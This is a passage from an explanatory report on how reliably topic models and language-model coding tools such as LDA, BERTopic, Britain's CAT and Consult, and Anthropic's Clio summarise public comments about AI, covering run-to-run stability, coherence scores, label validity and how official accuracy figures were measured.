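Hoyle and colleagues separated the effects of settings and seeds more carefully. They compared LDA, fitted by Gibbs sampling, with four neural-network models on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress. In one test, each of a model's ten runs used a different random combination of settings. In another, only the seed changed. The table shows the average distance between matched topics for the Wikipedia articles, with 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words. The distance gives more weight to the words at the top of each topic's word list, and it is 0 when the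 lists are identical.

| Model | Settings vary | Only the seed varies |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| SCHOLAR with knowledge distillation | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Dirichlet-VAE | 0.63 | 0.30 |

LDA's topics were the most stable in both tests, but Dirichlet-VAE's came close when only the seed varied. A researcher who varied only the seed would conclude that Dirichlet-VAE was very stable. Some of its improvement in the seed-only test may also come from better settings, because the researchers fixed them at values that had worked well on the other dataset.

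LDA wasn't the most stable model in every comparison. With 200 topics on the congressional bills, SCHOLAR with knowledge distillation had more stable word lists than LDA when only the seed varied. These results also don't settle how BERTopic compares with LDA, because BERTopic works by clustering embeddings and none of the four neural models does.

Word lists can make a model look more stable than it is. When only the seed varied, the distance between LDA's word lists in the table was 0.29, but the distance between its rankings of documents within each topic was 0.62. Topic shares depend on the documents, so two runs could have nearly identical word lists and still give different shares. The ranking measure may exaggerate the problem, though, because it gives the most weight to the top few documents, and tiny differences in their estimated mixtures can reorder them.

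### How a share moves when a topic splits

A small change in the topics can reverse a report's main finding. Suppose 240 of 1,000 comments are about jobs and 180 are about privacy, and two runs group all the comments in the same way except that the second divides jobs into two topics:

| Topic | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 24% | |
| Layoffs | | 13% |
| Young people's careers | | 11% |
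| Privacy | 18% | 18% |
| Four other topics | 14.5% each | 14.5% each |

A report based on the first run would name jobs as the leading concern, six points ahead of privacy, while one based on the second would put privacy first, five points ahead of layoffs. The ARI between the two runs is 0.89, higher than Egger's typical figure, so high overall agreement doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Merging topics has the opposite effect. If a third run combined privacy with copyright, one of the four other topics, the new topic would have 32.5%.

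In the education study, the three topics that coders often confused made up 12.1%, 10.8% and 7.8% of the records. If LDA had merged them, a single topic about cheating would have accounted for 30.7% of the records, nearly three times the share of the next largest topic.

Its finding about jobs is even more sensitive. The topic AI Job Displacement, which the researchers call niche, has 0.9% of the records. But Career & Personal Economic Anxiety, with 10.2%, also includes people who worry that AI will threaten their careers. When the researchers removed the irrelevant records and fitted LDA again, the displacement topic merged into the one about career anxiety. Depending on how the records are divided into topics, fear of losing work to AI could appear to make up about 1% of these discussions or as much as 11%.

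### What analysts can do

The first remedy is to run the model many times, with different seeds and reasonable alternative settings. This is often practical. In the education study, LDA took about 2.3 hours on an ordinary processor, so 20 runs would take about two days. Software can help with the comparison. *TopicCheck*, by Chuang, Roberts and colleagues, presents an interactive tool that aligns topics from different runs so that a researcher can see which ones recur. Denny and Spirling provide software that examines how sensitive the findings are to different ways of cleaning the text.

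An analyst who needs a single set of topics can choose a prototype run, the one most similar to all the others. If three runs have ARIs of 0.8 between A and B, 0.7 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C, run A is the prototype because it has the highest average, 0.75. This guards against reporting an unusual run, and it is better than choosing whichever run has the most appealing topics. The other runs still matter, because if 12 runs divide comments by subject and 8 divide them by author, the prototype will probably come from the 12, and readers won't learn about the other 8.

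Consensus methods combine the runs instead of choosing one. Hoyle and colleagues collected the topics from ten runs, grouped similar ones, and averaged the word probabilities and document shares within each group. They measured how well the combined topics matched categories people had assigned to the documents. The combined topics matched better than those from the median run in 97% of comparisons, and better than those from the best run in 52%. This result is stronger evidence than stability alone because it suggests that combining runs can also bring topics closer to categories people recognize.

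Egger instead records how often each pair of documents falls in the same topic across many runs. Suppose the sample comment about polite chatbots shares a topic with comments on AI companions in six runs out of ten and with comments on manners in the other four. Its consensus scores with those two groups are 0.6 and 0.4. A final clustering step uses these scores to form the topics, and would probably put this comment with AI companions. The scores are worth keeping because they show which comments lie on the boundary between topics.

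Egger describes the results as nearly free of random variation. Across three seeds, the method's match with known categories had a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.021 for LDA and 0.026 for BERTopic. However, two runs can match the categories equally well while making different mistakes, so the groups may differ even when the score is steady. The AI-art study *When Algorithms Meet Artists* measured agreement more directly, and its consensus map raised the agreement index from 0.56 to 0.71.

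Combining runs into a consensus works best when the runs are variations on one solution. If half of them divide comments by subject and half by author, an average may describe neither division. Analysts should therefore check whether the runs fall into distinct groups before combining them.

Combining topics into broader groups can also help, because a comment that moves between two topics in the same group no longer affects the result. In the table above, combining layoffs with young people's careers would give jobs 24% in both runs. The education study's coders also agreed more often on clusters than on topics, and kappa rose as well, so having fewer options doesn't fully explain the improvement. But the researchers formed the clusters by hand from the topics for seed 42, and they don't report how the clusters' shares changed with other seeds.

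Broad groups also give less guidance about what people want. The largest cluster in the study, Academic Integrity, contains 37.1% of the records. It includes posts from teachers who want to catch students using AI and from students who say a detector wrongly flagged their work. A university could learn from this figure that the subject matters to people on these forums, but not whether to buy or ban a detector.

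Whatever method the analyst chooses, they should report the range of results. To calculate it, they have to define a concern, such as losing work to AI, and decide which topics in each run belong to it. They could then report that this concern accounted for 19% to 26% of comments across 20 runs and ranked above privacy in 17 of them. A reader would know that the ranking is fairly stable but a difference of two or three points means little. The range covers only the seeds and settings the analyst tried, and every run used comments from the same people, so it is not a margin of error for public opinion.

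## Whether topics match what human readers find

A model can return the same topic in every run without that topic meaning anything to a reader, so someone has to compare the model's output with what people see in the comments. A reader may see what a topic's words have in common and still find that its label doesn't fit the documents. For example, the leading words "friend, companion, lonely, love, talk" make sense together, but the label "Demand for AI companions" would be wrong if half the comments object to such companions. Even a set of accurately labelled topics may not match the categories the researcher cares about, such as requests for politeness.

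### Whether the words make sense together

Developers of topic models usually judge this with a coherence score. The most common one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), depends on how often words occur near each other. For two words it is

$$\text{NPMI}=\frac{\log\bigl(p_{12}/(p_1 p_2)\bigr)}{-\log p_{12}}$$

Here $p_1$ is the proportion of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain the first word, $p_2$ is the proportion that contain the second, and $p_{12}$ is the proportion that contain both. The stretches come from a reference corpus, which may be the comments or a larger source such as Wikipedia. A pair scores 1 if the words only appear together, 0 if they co-occur as often as expected by chance, and −1 if they never co-occur. A topic's score is usually the average over all pairs of its leading words.

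Suppose "friend" appears in 10% of the stretches and "companion" in 5%. They would appear together in 0.5% by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, the pair scores log(0.04/0.005) / −log(0.04) = 0.65. If "polite" appears with each of them only as often as chance predicts, the other two pairs score 0, and a topic made of these three words scores the average of the three pairs, 0.22.

Coherence scores replaced perplexity, an earlier measure of how well a model predicts the words in unseen documents. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues found in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) that models with better perplexity tended to produce topics that people judged to be worse. To collect those judgments, they invented the word-intrusion test. A person sees several of one topic's top words, plus one word that is prominent only in another topic, and tries to pick out the intruder. In the list "painting,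 paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems", most people would pick "casualties". If the topic has no clear subject, people can only guess, and with six words they will be right about 17% of the time.

Later research found that NPMI agreed reasonably well with human judgments of LDA's topics, and developers then largely stopped asking people to judge topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that proposed neural-network topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested the claim with human readers.

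To run that test, the researchers fitted LDA and two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model, to Wikipedia articles and to *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics per model. For each corpus, they drew 40 of the 150 topics at random. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic in each of two tasks: word intrusion, and rating how related the topic's words were on a three-point scale.

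Dirichlet-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, with LDA second, but human evaluation showed no clear winner. Crowdworkers found the intruder 70% to 80% of the time for every model, and their average ratings fell between 2.5 and 2.8. Dirichlet-VAE did better on intrusion, while LDA did better on ratings.

Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often automatic scores favor one model when human scores do not. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and compared the automatic scores with the human ones. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI had no counterpart in the human scores, depending on the task and the corpora. The lowest rate for any automatic score was 19%.

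Some of the *New York Times* topics show how the two can diverge:

| Leading words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Workers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, new_york_city | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

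NPMI gives higher scores to words that often appear close together, as the abbreviations in the first row do in company earnings reports. "Medicaid" and "welfare" are clearly related but may not appear within ten words of each other. The second row also shows a problem with the human test. Its words come from property listings, so the topic makes sense for that newspaper, but a worker who sees only the words can't know that.

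The same bias could affect a consultation. If the comments serve as the reference corpus, a topic made from a form letter would score very well, because the letter's stock phrases nearly always appear together. The comparisons of BERTopic and LDA on Hindi and Dutch texts also relied on coherence scores, so they are weak evidence about which method produces topics readers would prefer.

Single-word intrusion can also be too hard. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) instead gave workers four sets of four words, three sets from one topic and one from another. The topics came from 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. For a model with 100 topics, workers found the intruding set nearly 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did worse on a model with 500 topics, and worst on one that the researchers had stopped after a single step of fitting.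 So researchers can use the test to tell a good model from a bad one on the same corpus, but it has no pass mark, because technical documents make it harder for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Whether the label fits

None of these tests involves the topic's label, which is often all that a minister or product manager sees. One topic from the senators' posts had the leading words "health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental, medicare". Ying and colleagues point out that a reader might take it to be about healthcare or about reproductive rights. A finding that women in Congress discuss the topic more than men would mean something different under each reading.

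They therefore tested two sets of labels, one careful and one cursory, for 20 of the topics. Members of the research team wrote the careful labels after reading each topic's words and 50 of its documents. Research assistants wrote the cursory labels from the words alone. One topic was labeled "Drug Abuse" in the careful set and "Prescription Medicine" in the cursory set, and another was labeled "Student Loan/Debt" in the careful set and "Economy" in the cursory set.

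Crowdworkers then read a post and saw four labels. In one task, three labels belonged to the post's leading topics and the worker had to find the one that didn't. In the other, the worker had to choose the only label that belonged to the post's main topic. All the posts were about domestic policy, but some of the wrong labels came from military and foreign affairs.

| Task | Wrong labels | Correct with careful labels | Correct with cursory labels |
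|---|---|---|---|
| Find the label that doesn't belong | Domestic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the label that doesn't belong | Military or foreign | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Choose the best label | All domestic | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Choose the best label | All military or foreign | 96.4% | 91.8% |

Labels based on word lists worked well enough for telling domestic policy from foreign affairs. They were much less reliable for telling one domestic subject from another, and even the careful labels failed fairly often. Reports about AI often depend on these finer distinctions. Hardly anyone would confuse a topic about privacy with one about jobs, but the topics on job displacement and career anxiety in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* are easier to confuse.

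A batch of 500 such tasks cost between $20 and $60 and took from a few hours to a few days, so most organizations that can afford a consultation could afford the check. But the workers judge only posts that the model has already placed under a topic, so the check can't reveal posts on the same subject that the model has put elsewhere. Suppose 120 of 1,000 comments concern privacy and the model finds only 60 of them. Workers might approve of the label on all 60, yet the report would give privacy 6% instead of 12%. Ying and colleagues add that their tests don't show whether topic proportions are valid as numerical measurements. A comment with a 40% share of a topic may not be twice as much about it as a comment with 20%.

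A newer test, *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses the blind spot. It lets readers name the topics themselves. A reader sees 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and writes a label. The reader then scores seven more documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fit that label, and ranks them. The model's estimates of how closely these documents relate to the topic range from high to low, with one document estimated to have almost no connection. If the model's topic matches the reader's category, the two rankings should agree.

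The researchers applied this to LDA, BERTopic and the Contextualized Topic Model (CTM), another neural model. For each model, they used eight topics from Wikipedia articles and eight from summaries of bills in the US Congress. LDA agreed best with the readers and BERTopic worst. For several BERTopic topics, readers tended to put the documents in the opposite order from the program. NPMI was essentially unrelated to how well a topic did, with average correlations between −0.18 and 0.01.

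That is a good result for a method from 2003, but it may not hold for comments about AI. LDA has far more words to work with in an encyclopedia article than in a Reddit comment, and the researchers ran BERTopic with its default settings.

### Whether the topics are the right ones

A topic can have coherent words and a fair label and still be wrong for the research question. Political scientists have faced this problem since they adopted topic models. In *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, Quinn, Monroe and colleagues inferred the subjects of legislative speeches from their word choices instead of fixing the subjects in advance. When subjects come from the data, the researcher has to establish afterwards that they measure something worth measuring.

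Researchers in this tradition check several kinds of validity. The examples below are for a topic labelled "Losing work to AI".

| Kind of validity | What it requires | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The documents share a meaning, and related topics are related in a sensible way | Readers find that the comments concern lost work, and the topic is closer to pay than to chatbot manners |
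| Convergent | The topic agrees with other measures of the same thing | Comments with a high share of the topic are the ones that human coders assign to job loss |
| Discriminant | The topic differs from measures of other things | Its share doesn't simply follow how negative or how long a comment is |
| Predictive | The topic responds to outside events as it should | Its share rises after a large employer replaces staff with AI |
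| Hypothesis | The topic can help to test a claim of interest | It can show whether translators raise the subject more often than plumbers |

These checks require knowledge of the subject, which is why Ying and colleagues regard them as the gold standard. They cite a study of US senators' press releases, which showed that senators wrote more about an issue when they chaired a committee that dealt with it. This pattern was already known, so a model that missed it would have been hard to trust. Researchers who modelled discussions in Indian village assemblies, a setting closer to a public consultation, compared their topics with survey answers from people who had observed the meetings.

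The last kind of validity is easy to misuse. One result can't both validate a topic and confirm a hypothesis, but an analyst might expect artists to care most about copyright, find a topic that artists raise more than others do, and take this as proof both that the topic measures concern about copyright and that the expectation was right. Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond standardization*, call this a trap and recommend using the topics to form a hypothesis, then testing it with another method.

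Roberts and colleagues compare human coding with their structural topic model for survey answers. Both can produce the same kinds of figures, but with human coding the researcher must choose the categories first, usually from theory and a reading of some answers. With the model, the researcher interprets the results after running it.

If the topics don't match what the researcher had in mind, Roberts and colleagues suggest either rethinking the theory or keeping it and going back to human coders. Human coding matters for rare requests. A coder whose instructions include "wants the AI to be polite" can tag the sample comment even if nobody else has mentioned politeness, while a topic model would probably miss the request.

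The two approaches also work together, with the model giving coders an overview before they settle on categories. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, tested this with 60 people, who each spent an hour creating labels for congressional bills. Everyone had software that suggested which bill to label next. Three groups of 15 also saw the bills arranged by topic, each group using a different model: LDA, a version of LDA that adapts to the user's labels, or CTM. The researchers trained a classifier on each person's labels, used it to sort the remaining bills, and compared the results with categories that political scientists had agreed on.

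All three groups with topics made faster early progress than the group without them, and those with CTM did best. Coherence again predicted label quality poorly. In simulated labelling on the same bills, the Embedded Topic Model had nearly twice LDA's coherence score (0.13 against 0.07) but produced the worst labels of any topic model. CTM produced the best labels with a coherence score of 0.09.

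CTM beat LDA in this study but lost to it in *ProxAnn*, perhaps because the two studies tested the models on different tasks. CTM's keywords are more specific, and Li and colleagues think this helps people come up with labels for individual documents, even though the topics look less tidy. *ProxAnn* tested whether a model ranked documents in the same order as a reader. An organization that wants help writing a codebook might therefore choose CTM, while one that plans to publish the model's own percentages might choose LDA. Six specialists in disaster preparedness later tried the two models on their own documents, and CTM again came out slightly ahead, but with three people per model this adds little evidence.

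### When human readers disagree

Human readers also disagree with each other about which topic a comment belongs to. The two reviewers in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* chose the same topic for only 43% of posts, so it may seem unfair to fault a model for disagreeing with human readers.

People do agree, however, when the category is clear. Before the main experiment in *ProxAnn*, Hoyle and colleagues had people do the same tasks with six groups of articles that Wikipedia's editors had already categorized. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can also handle more than two readers and scores on a scale. Alpha was 0.80 when readers scored how well documents fit the category and 0.86 when they ranked them. When readers scored fit to the models' topics, average alpha was between 0.55 and 0.71 for Wikipedia articles and between 0.31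 and 0.37 for congressional bills. The topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes.

Low agreement is therefore often due to the category rather than careless readers. If people use a label to cover different things, a percentage attached to it has no fixed meaning. Two coders can even report the same percentage while agreeing on only half the comments behind it, as in the earlier kappa example. Readers' knowledge also matters. Legislation is harder for crowdworkers than encyclopedia articles, which could explain some of the low agreement on the bills.

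If readers agree with one another but not with the model, the model is probably wrong. Hoyle and colleagues found that BERTopic left relevant documents out of a topic because it puts each document in only one group. LDA sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because no other topic fit better. If readers disagree with one another, a different algorithm may not help until someone splits the topic or defines it more precisely.

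Agreement with human coders can't show that software is better than those coders, though some organizations suggest theirs is. If a coder sorts 100 comments and gets 20 wrong, a model that sorts every comment correctly will match the coder on 80, while a model that makes all the same mistakes will match on 100. The worse model gets the higher score, and the scores alone can't show that this ranking is wrong.

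Britain's Consult tool is a harder case because it agreed with each of two expert groups slightly more than they agreed with each other. Consult could be making fewer idiosyncratic mistakes than either group, or it could tend to tag in the same way as both, such as by tagging whatever a response mentions first. To tell these apart, the department would need a better standard than either group's first attempt, such as tags the experts settled on after discussing each disagreement. Where a category is vague, more discussion may only show that there is no right answer to compare the software with.

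The difficulty remains when a language model replaces the readers. In *ProxAnn*, the best language models did the readers' tasks about as well as a randomly chosen person. But Hoyle and colleagues note that each model stands in for only one reader, and disagreement among several readers is one of the strongest signs of a bad topic.

### How often studies check

Published studies vary widely in what they check. Ying and colleagues found 20 articles that used topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen printed lists of the topics' words, and more than half offered no other evidence of what the topics meant. Four reported statistical measures of fit. Five reported a check designed for the study, but some of these checks covered very little. One article compared only two of its model's 450 topics with outside events. Many researchers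 probably also read plenty of documents, but readers can't assess work that an article doesn't describe.

Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues reviewed 789 studies from 2004 to March 2022 and found no sign that researchers were settling on a standard set of checks. The average study used about four methods, and the combinations were as varied at the end of the period as a decade earlier. The reviewers doubt that a universal standard would make sense, because a model that summarizes documents well may be bad at tracking a theme over time.

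The review can't show how many studies skip validation, because it included only papers that used a word such as "valid" or "validation" about their topic model. Adding that search term cut the initial results from 8,878 papers to 1,556, although some of the excluded papers may have described such checks in other words.

Even in this favourable sample, few studies ran the check most relevant to a percentage, which is measuring the model's errors against a standard such as human coding. Among studies that used topic models to answer a question about society, 23% did this, while 77% inspected the topics for plausibility. An analyst can notice that a topic makes no sense by reading through the topics, but needs hand-coded comments to discover that the model has missed half the comments about privacy.

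## Language models as theme finders and coders

Large language models can propose themes for a set of comments, as topic models do, and assign comments to the categories in a codebook, as human coders do. They describe themes in sentences instead of word lists, and they can give one comment several codes, so the sample comment about a polite chatbot can count towards both manners and friendship.

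### Two ways to find themes

Language models can become less accurate when the input is very long, so analysts rarely give one a whole consultation and ask what people want. One alternative is to look for themes in small batches of comments and then merge the results. Britain's Department for Transport built a tool that does this with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for AI. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how the tool handles each question:

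1. A language model receives the question, some background and a batch of responses, and lists the themes it finds.
2. The program repeats this for every batch, then shuffles all the responses and goes through them again.
3. A language model merges similar themes from all the batches and writes a title and description for each.
4. Officials read a random sample of the responses, then reword, combine, delete or add themes.
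5. Several models check every response against the final list. A theme counts as present only if most of them assign it.

The department tested the first three steps against 165 themes that people had found in the answers to 11 questions. CAT found 75% of them overall, and between 57% and 85% for individual questions. Only half of the themes CAT produced matched one of the 165. People may have missed the others or thought them unimportant, or the model may have invented them, but the evaluation didn't show which. Another language model judged which themes matched, and it made some mistakes.

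Anthropic's Clio groups texts first and names the groups afterwards. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, explain how it sorts people's conversations with Claude:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. An encoder turns each answer into an embedding, and k-means groups the embeddings.
3. A language model examines some conversations from each group and writes a title and summary.
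4. The program combines the groups into broader categories, using k-means and a language model again.
5. Analysts explore the categories on an interactive map.

The question asked in the first step largely determines what the groups will be about. If an analyst used this method on public comments and asked for each comment's subject, the sample comment might become "chatbots as friends" and be grouped with posts by people who enjoy AI companions. If the analyst asked what the writer wants from AI, the answer might be "politeness without fake friendship", which is much closer to a want.

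Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. But Anthropic had generated each conversation from a category, so the conversations were probably easier to sort than real comments. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study in which language models found far more of the correct themes in artificial responses than in real ones.

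Britain's Consult tool also uses topic modelling to find themes and then language models to assign responses to them. The Department for Transport tried combining language models with clustering, but the combination did no better than language models alone.

### Who decides what counts as a theme

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four ways of finding themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. They summarize the results in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026):

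| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The deepest analysis, including assumptions that the documents left unstated |
| A statistical topic model | 14 rough topics, without quotations |
| GPT-4 in a chat window, with a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to 9 |

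All four methods covered the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but they differed in speed, depth and how much control people had over the interpretation. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among them. They recommend the chat-based method as a default because it leaves the interpretation to people and gives quotations that a reader can check. They used the experts' reading as the standard for depth, so the comparison couldn't show whether the experts had missed anything.

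The script processed each document separately, which produced many overlapping themes, so the researchers had to write rules for combining them. As Turobov and Coyle put it, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist." If officials used a rule that merged comments about chatbot manners with comments about AI companions, they could no longer report how many people wanted politeness. A better model might follow the rule more consistently, but that would not show whether the rule was good.

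### Coding posts with a fixed codebook

To code comments, an analyst gives a language model the codebook's definitions along with each comment and asks which codes apply. The model needs no training on hand-coded examples, but the analyst still needs such examples to measure how often it is wrong.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* used this method on posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers started with 595,403 posts that contained terms related to generative AI. They trained a small language model on hand-labelled posts to find those that discussed AI's effects on society, and it selected 203,657. They read samples of posts and refined a codebook until it had 12 topics and a category for posts that fit none of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese language model, then gave each selected post one or more topics, a main topic and a stance.

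The researchers compared DeepSeek's codes with human codes for a stratified sample of 200 posts:

| What the model coded | Agreement with human codes |
|---|---|
| Main topic | 88% (kappa 0.869) |
| Stance | 80% (kappa 0.716) |
| All topics in a post | F1 of 0.75 |

The model was better at recognizing a post's topic than whether the post was for or against AI. Stance is at least as important as topic in a report on what people want.

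The high kappa for the main topic doesn't apply to the study's best-known percentages. The 37.33% share for work and productivity counts every post that received this topic, whether or not it was the main one, so the relevant score is the F1 of 0.75. The sample used for the check is also small. If it were a simple random sample, the 80% agreement on stance would have a margin of error of five to six percentage points. The sample averages only about 15 posts per category, which is too few to show reliably which topics the model codes badly.

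The first model also made errors. In a test on 280 posts, it found about 80% of the relevant ones. DeepSeek never received the posts that the first model missed, so they would have been absent from the results even if DeepSeek had coded perfectly.

### What the official accuracy figures measure

British evaluations of consultation tools mostly use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a tool's codes that are right) and recall (the share of the right codes that the tool finds). If a reviewer codes the sample comment as "friendship" and "manners" and a tool codes it only as "friendship", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluations average this score over all responses.

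Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Staff also reviewed each of the 2,000 responses by hand, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). In *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, Makinson and colleagues (2025) give an F1 of 0.76 and say that Consult ranked the themes almost exactly as the reviewers did.

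In a much larger test, 125 people reviewed Consult's coding of responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), written by the government team that built the tool, reports an F1 of 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, against 0.710 between two reviewers. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers saw Consult's codes and changed any they disagreed with, instead of coding the responses from scratch.

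This design favours Consult even if reviewers are careful. Suppose two reviewers each change its codes for 20 of 100 responses, chosen independently. Each agrees with Consult on 80 responses. But both reviewers leave only about 64 unchanged, and they may change the 4 or so they both correct in different ways, so they agree with each other on about 64 to 68. Consult would then look closer to each reviewer than the reviewers are to each other. The result would be different if both reviewers often made the same corrections, so the actual scores suggest that Consult made few mistakes obvious enough for everyone to fix, but they don't show that it codes better than people.

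The two scores also come from different phases of the evaluation, and experts gave feedback on the themes between the phases. The Incubator's results show a large increase between phases for responses from a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86 against one reviewer on the same three questions. The increase could reflect clearer themes or more lenient reviewers, as well as better coding.

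The Department for Transport ran a blind test of CAT, in which people coded the responses without seeing CAT's codes. It also tested CAT in live consultations, where social researchers edited the codes CAT produced.

| Test | Responses | Could people see the tool's codes? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | 2,000 | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 70,738 answers to 17 questions | Yes | 0.816 |
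| CAT, blind test | 9,098 answers to 11 questions | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | 720 answers to 7 questions | Yes | 0.93 |

CAT's scores of 0.75 and 0.93 come from different consultations, so differences between the responses may explain some of the gap. But people tend to accept a suggested answer, so the blind score is the better guide to how closely a tool matches independent coders. Even that score may be optimistic, because people supplied the themes in the blind test, and a model that has to find its own themes can't assign responses to any it misses. The Department for Transport cites an earlier study in which a model had to find the themes as well as assign them, and the best F1 was only 0.45.

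CAT also assigned themes too often in the blind test, with an average recall of 0.90 but a precision of 0.71. If human coders found a theme in 100 of 1,000 responses, CAT would, at those rates, assign it to 90 of them and to about 37 others, raising the theme's share from 10% to 12.7%. In the live consultations, researchers noticed that CAT sometimes assigned themes based on too little evidence and occasionally got a response's sentiment wrong. Consult, by contrast, seems to assign too few themes, since reviewers of the benefits consultation added 19,047 codes and removed only 6,498.

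Such errors affect a ranking less if the themes differ clearly in size. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' changes moved the common themes by half a place on average, and none moved by more than three places. In CAT's blind test, the correlation between the tool's ranking and the human ranking averaged 0.86 but fell to 0.51 for a question where many themes were about equally common.

CAT gives each percentage a confidence interval, but the interval covers only the variation between samples of responses. If the tool assigns a theme too often, a large consultation will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. A hand-coded sample can help correct this. The department's internal guidance encourages officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage, partly because of coding errors and partly because respondents choose to take part.

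Canada has published much less about its accuracy. ISED says human reviewers "validated and refined" the output of its four language models, and it claims a success rate of at least 90%, but this is hard to compare with the British results. If reviewers saw each category before judging it, the figure may be as flattering as CAT's live scores. If it is the raw agreement on whether each theme is present, it would be slightly lower than CAT's 93% in the blind test, where kappa was 0.71. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that ISED did not disclose its prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

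### Prompts, models and statistical conclusions

A language model's codes can change when an analyst rewords the prompt, even if the meaning stays the same. The Department for Transport found CAT sensitive to such minor changes, and its staff had to rewrite and retest the prompts whenever they upgraded the model. An accuracy score therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt and codebook. The order of the responses can also affect which themes a model finds, so CAT shuffles the responses.

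A model's confidence is not much help in finding its errors. The department found that the model gave every answer a probability close to 100%, even those that reviewers thought were wrong.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes a study's conclusions. They collected 37 coding tasks from published social science, such as classifying stance or topic, and had 18 language models code the texts with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human codes and again with the codes from every combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's codes showed a significant difference where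 the human codes didn't, missed one that the human codes showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

The largest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures average the error rates for hypotheses with a real difference and those without one. An analyst who ignored the data and always answered "no difference" would also score 50%, so the smallest models were close to useless. Missed differences were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology or how a text frames an issue.

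Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among the models and prompts in the study. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, hide 98% of the real differences, and reverse 68% of them. The wording of a prompt could change the answer to a particular question, but no style of prompt was reliably safer, and the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. The best warning sign was a result close to the threshold for statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70%.

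These tests used models from the generation of GPT-4o, and newer ones probably make fewer coding errors. But better coding only reduced the risk, and the researchers had made the tasks easier by excluding texts on which human coders disagreed. They recommend that analysts choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. They also found that using 100 human-coded texts alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for a mixture of human and uncorrected model codes. However, such a small sample will miss many real differences.

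### What summaries leave out

Finding themes in batches can easily lose rare requests. Suppose 5 of 5,000 responses ask for polite chatbots, and the program randomly divides the responses into 50 batches of 100. About four times out of five, no batch will contain more than one of these 5 responses. If the model lists only the main themes of each batch, politeness will be missing when the themes are merged, and reshuffling the responses is unlikely to help. Clio deliberately discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts, to protect privacy.

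CAT has a separate step that looks for rare but useful ideas, which the department calls golden insights. In live consultations, CAT found 90% of the golden insights on the final list. But officials compiled that list by checking CAT's suggestions and reading a sample of responses. A sample of 200 responses would have an 18% chance of including any of the five requests for politeness, so officials would probably not notice if CAT missed them.

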